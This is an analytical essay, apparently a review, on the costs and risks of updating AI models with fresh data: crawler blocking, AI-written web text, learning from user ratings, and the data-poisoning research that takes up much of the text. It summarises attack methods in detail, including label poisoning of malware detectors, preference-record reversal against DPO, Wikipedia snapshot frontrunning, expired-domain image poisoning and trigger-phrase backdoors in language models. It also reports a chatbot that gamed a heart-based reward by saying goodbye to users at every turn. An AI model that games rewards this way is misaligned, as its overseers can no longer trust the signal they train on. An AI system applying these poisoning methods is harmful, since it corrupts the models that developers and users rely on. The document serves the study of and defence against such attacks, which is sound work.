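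Kandpal and Raffel chose low rates on purpose. Thirty words a minute is a typing speed, with no time for thought or research. Their formula gives a price of $85,560 for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whereas its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, not counting printing. On the other hand, the formula applies the same price to every word, including advertising copy that no developer would pay anyone to rewrite. The estimate supports their argument that developers should pay writers, but it doesn't describe any developer's budget. By the same formula, the text that Li and colleagues took from Common Crawl for free for one monthly update (2.9 billion tokens, or roughly 2.2 billion words) would cost about $4.7 million to write.

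A developer who uses free web text still pays to download, store and filter it, as well as paying for the computing the update requires. The main payments for text go to publishers and to hired experts. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They work for Cloudflare, which sells website owners tools for blocking crawlers and so has an interest in a market for content.

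Few of these agreements have public prices. Reddit's prospectus for its 2024 share sale disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the same year that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. When a term ends, the developer has to pay again or go without the new articles and posts.

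Expert-written examples cost far more per word than web text. Mercor, a company that hires specialists to write and grade material for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. An expert who writes 500 words an hour at that rate costs $170 per thousand words, about 80 times Kandpal and Raffel's figure. The cost recurs in subjects where the correct answers change. A worked proof in algebra stays correct, so the developer pays for it once, but advice on tax law or a software library needs rewriting whenever the rules or the software change.

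### Sites that turn crawlers away

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may visit and which parts of the site they may access. The file cannot block a crawler, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, documented the first wave of refusals. They used archived copies of robots.txt files and terms of service to trace how the rules had changed since 2016 on the websites behind three text collections built from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in these collections came from sites that fully barred at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%. Among the largest sources it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%.

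Those figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counted as restricted even if it barred only one company. In the largest sources of C4, sites barring OpenAI accounted for 25.9% of tokens and sites barring Common Crawl for 13.3%. But robots.txt understates how many owners object. Sites supplying 45% of C4's tokens restricted crawling in their terms of service, which most crawlers don't read.

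Later surveys count websites instead of tokens, so their figures don't continue the earlier series. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in August and September 2025, 9.5% of the million most-visited sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler and 10.6% blocked OpenAI's. Among the top thousand sites, a quarter blocked OpenAI's. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) reports that 17.8% blocked Common Crawl among the 6,368 top-10,000 sites whose robots.txt AnswerIndex could read. Another 715 sites denied access to the file. AnswerIndex first counted these as blocking everything, which gave 26.1%, but corrected the figure because the robots.txt standard lets crawlers treat an unavailable file as permission to crawl.

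Most small companies do not block AI crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined 569 startup websites and found that 82% did not mention any AI crawler in their robots.txt. By contrast, Press Gazette found that only nine of 50 leading news sites allowed Common Crawl's crawler.

The refusals change the mix of text as well as reducing the amount. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades news outlets, and found that 55.4% of outlets with high factual reporting blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those with low factual reporting. The share of FineWeb tokens from the highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% in its first 2020 release to 0.26% in 2025. These outlets supply a tiny part of the collection, but they report new events most reliably. Over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that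 were closed to Common Crawl by August 2025, so the developer still has the old copies but can't get the updates.

Data owners also refuse permission in ways that a collector can easily miss. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. Among English-language samples from the 50 largest image hosts, 60% came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. They also estimated that 122 million samples carried a copyright notice in the caption, the image or the file's metadata, but very rarely in more than one of these. Text pages have fewer places for such notices, but a developer who checks only robots.txt will miss many objections there too.

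Websites are also moving from asking crawlers to stay away to blocking them. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of the web and can turn a crawler away before it reaches the site. In 2025 it began blocking training crawlers by default for new customers. Since 15 September 2026, it has blocked them by default on pages with advertising for new domains, according to Cloudflare (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that 17% of Cloudflare's sites were blocking AI training that month. Surveys of robots.txt may miss these blocks.

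In October 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft pledged to honour a single robots.txt signal for opting out of training (Moon, 2026, *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*). Site owners will no longer have to list each of those companies' crawlers by name, so more of them will probably opt out.

### AI-written pages

The pages that remain open increasingly contain text from earlier language models. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of usable pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots, ran automated detectors on them, and corrected for the detectors' mistakes using labelled texts and pages from before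 2022.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' figure for English pages is 32.8%. Both studies sampled Common Crawl and used the same detector, Open Pangram, though Visokay and colleagues added a second one for English. They also corrected for AI text that detectors miss and excluded very short pages. Both choices probably explain some of the gap, but neither study shows how much. The direction of change in the share of AI text is much better established than its level.

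New pages matter most to someone updating a model, and AI-generated text is more common on them than on the web as a whole. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. *Five Percent*, by the search-marketing company Graphite, estimates that about 50% of new English-language articles are mainly AI-generated, and reports that this share has hardly changed since early 2025. The AI-generated share of the whole web can still rise while the share of new articles holds steady, because each year's pages add to a stock that was once almost entirely human-written.

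AI-written text is least common on heavily linked and institutional sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages from the most heavily linked domains and 27.5% of pages from the least linked. They found it on about 6% of .gov and .edu pages, compared with 29.5% of .com pages. A developer could favour heavily linked sites, but the most popular sites are the most likely to block crawlers.

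Pages written by language models are a problem partly because the models make mistakes in fluent prose, and a page rarely shows whether anyone checked it. A model that trains on these mistakes may repeat them on new pages, much as a malware detector poisons itself when it learns from its own predictions. A second problem, model collapse, arises even if every page is accurate. Each model reproduces common kinds of text better than rare ones, so rare material gradually disappears as models train on the output of earlier models.

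A simple example shows how. Suppose the "text" consists of numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ₀². The first model estimates the mean and variance from *n* of these numbers and generates *n* new ones, on which the second model trains, and so on. A sample is on average slightly less spread out around its own mean than the distribution it came from. The variance that the *k*-th model learns is therefore, on average,

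$$\sigma_k^2 = \sigma_0^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k$$

With *n* = 100, the hundredth model has learned only 37% of the original variance, and the three-hundredth only 5%.

The usual reply is that developers keep their human text. If 10 of the 100 numbers in every round come from the original distribution, the average variance settles at about 95% of its original value. If each model trains on everything produced so far, including the first human sample, the average variance never falls below about 98%. Experiments with language models gave similar results. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues found that a small model got steadily worse when trained repeatedly on its own output, but only slightly worse when each round kept 10% of the original text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that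 adding generated data to the original data, instead of replacing it, prevented the collapse.

People also choose, edit and correct much of what they publish on the web with AI, unlike in these experiments. Total collapse therefore looks unlikely for a developer with a good archive. Mixing in old text protects the variety of what a model learns, but it doesn't correct false statements about last month's events.

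Text from before 2022 is useful because hardly any of it is AI-written. In Pew's samples from 2021 and 2022, an AI-text detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages, and most of those were probably false alarms. The date of capture matters more than the date printed on the page, which the owner can change. A copy that Common Crawl stored in 2019 can't contain ChatGPT's output. The old archive can therefore be trusted to be mostly human-written, but it may still contain errors or planted text.

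The archive also contains nothing about events after its pages were collected, and some of its pages go out of date, a problem known as concept drift. For example, a page from 2021 that names Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister is no longer correct. The archive may also shrink. In April 2026, a trade group wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN and NBC, asking it to remove their existing pages and stop collecting new ones, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

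### Learning from users

A company that runs a chatbot can also get current text from its users. They write millions of messages about whatever concerns them that day, and some point out wrong answers. The company already stores these conversations, so it pays almost nothing extra to collect them.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, studied WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that 26.5% of user messages were renewed attempts that added some feedback, such as a request for more detail, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. In one of their methods, a model uses the user's complaint to rewrite its unsatisfactory answer and is then trained to prefer the new version. This raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the users in that experiment were simulated, and their complaints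 came from expert-checked records of where each solution went wrong. Real users' corrections are sometimes wrong, and a model trained on them can learn those errors.

Ratings are easier to use than complaints but carry less information. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to messages from Meta's chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a model on a million examples to predict which answers would get one, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested two versions against a baseline on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

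| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is about 280 extra hearts per million messages. It came partly from a more cheerful tone and partly from gaming the measure. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, and the most strongly trained version sometimes did so at every turn to users who had not asked to leave. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward also worked against safety, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one.

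Lowering the weight on hearts reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, counting the predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. That would help against a model that flatters honest users, but the company would still have to deal with users who rate dishonestly.

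## How repeated updates help attackers: labels and user feedback

A user whose dishonest ratings fail to influence a chatbot at one update can try again before the next, as can a malware author who uploads misleading files to a public feed. Regular updating also leaves less time for checks and lets attackers study each new model before their next attempt. It can make a few planted examples a larger share of the training data, and it makes planted changes harder to spot among real ones.

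### Repeated chances

An attacker who wants to poison a model that its developer trains only once has to act before that training run. A company that updates its malware detector every month for three years gives the attacker 36 chances. If poison has a probability *p* of passing the company's checks at each update, and the updates are independent, the chance that it gets through at least once in *n* updates is

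$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If checks stop 98% of attempts (*p* = 2%) and an attacker tries once a month for three years (*n* = 36), the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 52%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because companies tend to use the same checks every month, and checks that catch an attacker's method in January will probably catch it in February too. Suppose one attacker in ten has a method that gets past the checks 20% of the time, and the other nine have methods that never do. The average chance of success at a single update is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success in 36 updates is only about 10%. If the same weakness determined the outcome of every attempt, so that all succeeded or all failed, the chance would stay at 2% however many updates there were.

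Better checks also lower the total. If the company halves the 2% each year, the chance over three years is 35%. If it cuts the figure by a tenth every month, the chance is 18% and hardly rises after that. An attacker who improves faster than the checks raises the total.

Repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice the attacker. Suppose that each month the attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of being caught and shut out for good. The risk of being caught lowers the attacker's chance of success within 36 months from 52% to 26%. But shutting someone out requires recognising their later uploads, which is difficult when uploads are anonymous. Even if an attack succeeds, it does lasting harm only if the planted behaviour survives later training.

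### Deadlines, short windows and drift

Frequent updates leave less time for steps that cannot be sped up. Antivirus engines often revise their verdicts for weeks, so a company that trains on last week's uploads has to use early verdicts. Testing the finished model also takes about as long after a week's new data as after a year's. More frequent updates do not in themselves reduce the share of files that analysts can inspect, because each update brings fewer new files. The company can still hold doubtful files back until a later update or postpone the release, but customers then use an older detector for longer.

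When drift is fast, the best training window is short, so it holds fewer honest examples to outweigh the planted ones. In the earlier calculation, making drift eight times faster cut the best window from 2,924 examples to 731. Fifty planted examples would make up 1.7% of the longer window and 6.8% of the shorter one.

A short window helps an attacker who has a fixed number of samples and can time them to fall inside it, but not one who uploads at a steady rate. Someone who supplies 1% of the incoming files supplies about 1% of the window, whatever its length. Planted samples also drop out of a short window sooner. At 100 labels a day, the attacker would have to replace them after about a week instead of a month.

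Real drift can make planted changes harder to notice. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) flipped labels in a stream of network traffic from internet-connected devices and counted the alarms from a drift detector. With a decision tree that updates on each example, there were 13 alarms on clean data and 13 when 40% of the labels were false. With a model that combines many such trees, the count rose from 0 to 15. This is weak evidence, because few real attackers could flip 40% of the labels. The single tree also scores the same as a classifier that gives every example the most common label, so its alarms are little evidence of how a useful detector would behave.

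It is harder for attackers to disguise their changes as drift if the company has a separate source of trusted files. A real change in how people write software should appear in those files too, so a change that appears only in anonymous uploads deserves a closer look.

### Learning from each release

An attacker can use each new detector to check whether the last attempt worked and study it before choosing the next set of files.

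Backdoor experiments by Severi and colleagues show roughly how much this access helps an attacker. They limited the attacker to changes that leave a Windows program working. The poisoned detector caught 55% of the malware carrying the trigger when the attacker designed the trigger on a substitute model, and 45% when the attacker could query the company's own model. Differences in how the attackers chose the trigger may account for part of the gap.

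Frequent updates also work against attackers, because what they learn by studying a model goes out of date when the company retrains it. Studying the model is risky too, because an attacker who tests marked malware where the company can see it gives the company an example of the trigger.

### Attacks on malware labels

In their main experiment, Severi and colleagues used a training set of 600,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, each described by 2,351 features. They found influential features with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's output. They then set eight of those features to fixed values in 6,000 harmless programs, 1% of the training set, and trained a detector based on decision trees. When they gave the same eight values to malware that a clean detector had caught, the poisoned detector caught less than 3% of it. Accuracy on ordinary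 programs changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

This attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless programs, which is often impossible in a working file. The restricted attackers described above did much less damage. The weakest one also saw only a fifth of the training data and used combinations of values already common in harmless programs so the planted files would blend in. Under this attack, detection of marked malware fell by about 11 percentage points with 1% poison and 40 with 4%. Severi and colleagues put the files straight into the training set, so the experiments don't test whether a company would have collected them from a public feed.

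In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) hid particular malicious programs from a detector that still caught the rest of their family. A company that tests each release on a few samples from every family would therefore see nothing wrong. The researchers added the trigger to the harmless programs most similar to the target. Detection of the target fell from 99.23% to zero, but this required poisoning 7.5% of the training set on average. For a company with ten million training files, that would be 750,000 planted files. The researchers estimate that complete success would take a few million files, and suggest that a state or a large company could manage it.

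Both of these are clean-label attacks, but more recent work makes antivirus engines supply false labels. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) describes AndroVenom, which adds a small, known malicious file to a harmless Android app, in a place that common feature extractors ignore. The app never runs the file, but antivirus engines recognise it and flag the whole app. The detector's training data then pairs the features of a harmless app with the label "malicious".

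Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 such apps to VirusTotal, where an average of 13 of 62 engines flagged each one. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without adding anything, and no engine flagged any of them. To keep false labels from reaching real companies, they then asked VirusTotal to delete the 160 altered apps and simulated the effect on training with about 41,000 apps. The table shows the percentage of malware each detector caught when set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless apps.

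| Detector | No poison | 1% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, DREBIN features | 60.1 | 56.9 | 39.7 | 23.4 |
| Boosted decision trees, DREBIN features | 85.2 | 83.9 | 76.8 | 71.8 |
| Neural network, DREBIN features | 54.9 | 43.3 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid features | 60.0 | 56.4 | 50.1 | 40.8 |
| Random forest, MalScan features | 67.8 | 66.0 | 62.8 | 56.2 |

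Lan and colleagues overstate these results when they describe 1% poison as enough for a "denial of service". With that much poison, four of the five detectors lost less than four points. The fifth, a neural network, lost about 12, though its results varied by more than that from run to run. At a looser setting, which flags 1% of harmless apps by mistake, no detector lost more than two points.

Making a detector flag one chosen app took far less poisoned data. Lan and colleagues simulated altered copies of TikTok, all labelled malicious. Adding five copies, 0.015% of the training set, made every detector flag the real TikTok in at least 80% of runs at the looser setting. At the stricter setting, the results were mixed, and the linear classifier never flagged TikTok, even after training on 1,000 copies.

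A filter similar to Curie, which removes examples whose labels disagree with their neighbours', did not solve the problem. With 100 planted copies, the attack still worked in at least 90% of runs at the looser setting, because the copies are one another's neighbours and all have the same false label. Even without an attack, the filter's milder version cut the MaMaDroid-based detector's detection rate from 58.9% to 35.3% at the stricter setting. For well-known apps, a company could use a simpler safeguard and refuse to learn from altered copies, which it could recognise because altering an app breaks its developer's digital signature.

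False "harmless" labels on malware would help a malware author more. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) modified malware to evade a detector, labelled it harmless and added it to the training data. When it made up 0.5% of the data, the share of modified malware that evaded the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The experiment assumes that the attacker can get malware labelled harmless.

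In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain false labels of both kinds. Antivirus engines often rely on short, specific patterns of bytes, while learned detectors combine evidence from much more of a file. Changing a few bytes can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while leaving the file almost the same to a learned detector. Unlike with AndroVenom, the attacker doesn't need to know which parts of a file the company's detector ignores.

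Yang and colleagues ran 13 antivirus engines on their own computers and used the combined verdicts to label Windows files. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets, made altered versions with reversed labels, and trained eight kinds of detector on data that included these versions. With 100 planted files per target, 3.7% of the training data in all, the detectors misclassified 92% of the original targets on average. With five files per target, 0.22% in all, they misclassified 56%. The average F1 on other programs fell only from 97.43% to 97.37%. Against the strongest of six defences, 82% of the attacks still succeeded.

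Altering files helped malware authors less in the test on VirusTotal. After alteration, the average number of engines that flagged a harmless file rose from 0 to 26, enough for most companies to label it malicious. For malware the average fell only from 52 to 29, so any usual voting rule would still label those files correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore showed that an attacker could damage the reputation of harmless software through a real labelling service, but they did not show that an attacker could hide malware this way.

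All five studies were laboratory experiments in which researchers planted the files, and where they used VirusTotal, they tested only the labels. The main results come from poisoning a single training set, so they don't measure how an attacker's chance of success accumulates over 36 updates.

### Learners that update continuously

Some models change with every new example or small batch, which makes the order of the data matter. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied a linear classifier with weights *w* that updates after each example:

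$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,(g_t + \lambda w_t)$$

Here *g_t* is the gradient of the error on the latest example, η_t is the step size, and the λ term shrinks the weights slightly to prevent overfitting. Each update multiplies the contribution of every earlier example by about 1 − η_tλ. In one of the paper's settings, with a constant step size of 0.005 and λ = 0.4, that factor is 0.998. By the end of the stream of 400 examples, the first example's contribution has shrunk to about 45%. An attacker who cares only about the final model should therefore alter late examples.

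If the step size falls quickly, early examples matter most. In their fast-falling schedule, the first step is 400 times as large as the last. Even after the shrinking, the first example has more than 200 times the influence of the last, other things being equal.

Wang and Chaudhuri's attacks automatically selected which part of the data stream to alter. When only the final model counted, they altered the end if the step size was constant or fell slowly, and the beginning if it fell quickly. They did more damage than attacks that ignored the order of the data, except on a simple artificial dataset. Damaging only the final model was easier than damaging every model along the way, and a malware author who needs just one vulnerable release faces that easier task.

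The attacker in these experiments knew the entire stream in advance, including examples that had not yet arrived. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, dropped that assumption and found that an attacker who plans only one step ahead can do about as well. They also worked out how batch size affects a simple linear model. Let *d* be the distance the model ends up from the right answers, where 0 means it gives the right answers and 1 means it gives the attacker's. If *P* is the number of examples per batch and *C* is the cost to the attacker of altering labels, then on average

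$$d = \frac{1}{1+\frac{P}{P+2}\,C}$$

With *C* = 1, the attacker moves the model 75% of the way when the model updates after every example, 55% with batches of ten, and 50% with very large batches. This gives the company another reason to collect a month of files before training instead of updating on each one.

If an attacker wants every answer reversed, 50% is also the point at which accuracy collapses. Below 50%, a model trained on very large batches still classifies everything correctly, so normal accuracy does not rule out interference. The formula assumes the attacker can alter every label in each batch, which is far more control than anyone has over VirusTotal.

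Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack that prepares the model over many harmless-looking steps and then breaks it in one. When a model takes a training step of size β on a batch, its loss on test data changes by approximately

$$-\beta\; g_{test}\cdot g_{batch}$$

where the two *g* terms are the gradients of the loss on the test data and on the batch. Normally these point in roughly the same direction, so the product is positive and the step reduces the test loss. During the preparation, the attacker makes small changes to the training data that keep accuracy steady but gradually turn the two gradients against each other for one chosen batch. Training on that batch then makes the model worse, even if the batch itself contains nothing unusual.

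In their most dramatic result, accuracy on a standard set of small photographs fell from 82% to 28% in a single step. This was in a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send in proposed changes to its weights. The attacker altered those changes directly, which nobody can do by uploading files. When the attacker could alter only images, the largest falls were about 12 points, and only when the attacker altered at least 60% of the images during the preparation. Altering 10% of the images lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

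The attacker also needs to know the model's current weights at every step. A company that tests each monthly detector before release would notice such a collapse and could keep the old version. The attack is more dangerous for systems that deploy every update immediately.

### False reports and poisoned ratings

The clearest account of attackers trying to mislead a model through feedback comes from email. A Google spokesperson told the Daily Dot that Gmail relies on "machine learning powered by user feedback" to catch spam, but spammers can also open accounts and give feedback. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail so that the filter would learn to let similar messages through. Bursztein, who worked on fighting abuse at Google, says the most common kind of data poisoning observed there is trying to shift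 a classifier's boundary in this way.

This is a company's account of attacks on its own product, and the attempts it describes may not have succeeded. The same spokesperson said that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If that is right, false reports have not disabled the filter, though a campaign could still have got through for a few days without bringing the average below that figure.

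The 2008 spam-filter attack mentioned earlier had already shown that a less protected filter could fail completely. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues needed to control only 1% of the SpamBayes filter's training messages. They also made it block legitimate messages they had chosen.

Chatbot ratings may be easier to distort than spam reports because honest users give so few. At the rate seen on Meta's chatbot, a million messages would receive about 1,000 hearts. If attackers added 100 more, theirs would make up 9% of the total.

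A dishonest user can also influence which answers are available to rate. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack in which a user prompts a language model to choose between a true answer and a false one, then upvotes the false one when it appears. After training on this feedback, the model made the false claim to other users too. The method worked for invented facts, such as the existence of a fictional animal, and for insecure code. The user only needed to be able to send prompts and rate answers. The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but a company that combines ratings from millions of people, or discards those from suspicious accounts, would be harder to influence.

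Ratings can mislead even when they are all honest. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines public rankings in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Someone who wants to promote a model can ask questions only in that model's strongest language. The researchers simulated this with up to 10,000 extra votes, about 10% of the dataset. The attack targets rankings, not training, but it also skews later tests that reuse the same questions. Checking for false votes would not detect the attack, just as checking for false labels misses clean-label poisoning.

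How many ratings an attacker needs is partly a mathematical question. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers and a record of which one people preferred. They assume that the attacker can reverse some of those records but cannot add new ones. For a simplified kind of model, reversing one record shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever state the model is in. The attacker therefore has to find a set of records whose shifts add up to the right total. This gives a minimum number of reversals:

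$$\text{reversals} \ge \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

Here β is a setting of the training method, and *g* is the gradient of the honest data's loss at the model the attacker wants. The size of *g* measures how strongly the honest data pull training away from that model. If β is 0.1 and the size of *g* is 20, the attacker must reverse at least 100 records. The number needed may be much higher, and for some targets no set of reversals works. Real chatbots are far more complicated than the models in this analysis.

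The honest records' contributions to *g* add up, so doubling the number of similar records roughly doubles both *g* and the number of reversals the attacker needs. The paper cites a similar result by Nika and colleagues (2025) for attackers who add new comparisons, in which the number needed grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. A company that trains on a year of ratings is therefore better protected from this kind of attack than one that trains only on last week's.

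## Poisoning through web text and public datasets

To plant text in a language model, an attacker has to get it into a dataset that developers use. For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already edit the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider with little money could gain that access.

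### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Many public image datasets list web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves, because storing and sharing billions of images would be expensive and could breach privacy or copyright. Years can pass between the publisher's review and a user's download. If a site's domain name expires in that time, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different things at the same address.

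The dataset LAION-400M lists about 400 million images. When Carlini and colleagues checked in 2022, 0.71% of them were hosted on expired domains. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 on these domains and controlled 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000, for a year. New datasets had the same weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000 on the day it was released.

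To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They served no images from the domains, but over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten pictures, they chose 1,000 captions that mentioned some unrelated object, such as an apple, and replaced the captioned images with that picture. This changed 0.00025% of the dataset per picture. A model trained on this copy gave six of the ten pictures the wrong label the researchers wanted. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already tried the method and found none.

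This trick doesn't work on a developer who downloads text from Common Crawl, because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves. The attacker has to have the planted text online when the crawler arrives, which is easier if the crawl schedule is predictable.

Wikipedia's schedule was. It asks developers not to crawl the live site and publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English edition, a new snapshot began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. If it reached an article five hours into the last snapshot, it would reach that article about five hours into the next. With *t*₀ as the start of the snapshot and *t_i* as the time when the software copies article *i*, the prediction is

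$$t_i \approx t_0 + \left(t_i^{prev} - t_0^{prev}\right)$$

Most predictions were accurate to within about half an hour. An attacker could therefore insert a false statement shortly before the software copied the article. Even if an editor removed the statement the same afternoon, it would remain in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. The timing doesn't need to be perfect, because about 32% of the reversions in their data came more than an hour after the edit.

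They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in one snapshot. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and it was often higher because smaller editions take less time to copy and are easier to predict. The researchers made no false edits and based these estimates on edit logs. The estimates don't account for the bans and rate limits that would stop anyone who tried to change hundreds of thousands of articles.

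An attacker who targets a single article would attract less attention and could try again at every snapshot. If each attempt independently had a 6.5% chance of success, 24 attempts in a year would give an 80% chance of at least one success. The true chance is probably lower, because editors who have removed a false statement tend to watch for it. The attack also works only if a developer trains on the snapshot that contains the edit.

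After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six of the datasets published a hash of each image, and the most popular download tool gained an option to discard images that don't match. But this check can discard most of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize and recompress images, so a strict check discards far more harmless images than poisoned ones, and LAION made its hashes optional. Carlini and colleagues also told researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and suggested changes to the timing of snapshots. The Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues reported no change to the schedule.

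Hashes help less with Common Crawl, because a page may already have contained planted text when the crawler copied it, and there is no earlier trusted version to compare it with.

### Why a larger corpus does not dilute the poison

In earlier experiments on pretraining, the attacker was assumed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, it gets harder as models and their training sets grow, which is why the amount of web text once looked like a protection.

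Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. In each case they tried 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, and they ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

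The attack worked on all four model sizes with 250 documents but not with 100. The researchers measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger means the text is noticeably broken, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every size.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
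| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model saw more than 20 times as much honest text as the smallest, and it learned the backdoor about as well.

This makes sense given how pretraining works. A model usually sees each document about once and adjusts its weights a little after every batch. A larger corpus adds more adjustments but doesn't shrink those from the planted documents. Honest pages also almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model learned to produce after it. Dilution does work against false preference records, because honest records directly contradict them. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. Their results are consistent with all of these explanations and don't show which are right.

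The researchers repeated the test on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, starting from a copy saved halfway through its training. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had seen. The attack needed more of them when the researchers packed many into one batch, perhaps because training updates the model only once per batch. Similarly, in fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones it took to make Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

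The Pythia test most closely resembles an update because it continues training an existing model. Li and colleagues simulated monthly updates of about 2.9 billion tokens each. At the length Souly and colleagues used, 250 documents would make up 0.014% of one such update. If the number of documents matters rather than their share, poisoning the update is as hard as poisoning the full corpus, even though this share is larger than the 0.00016% in the table.

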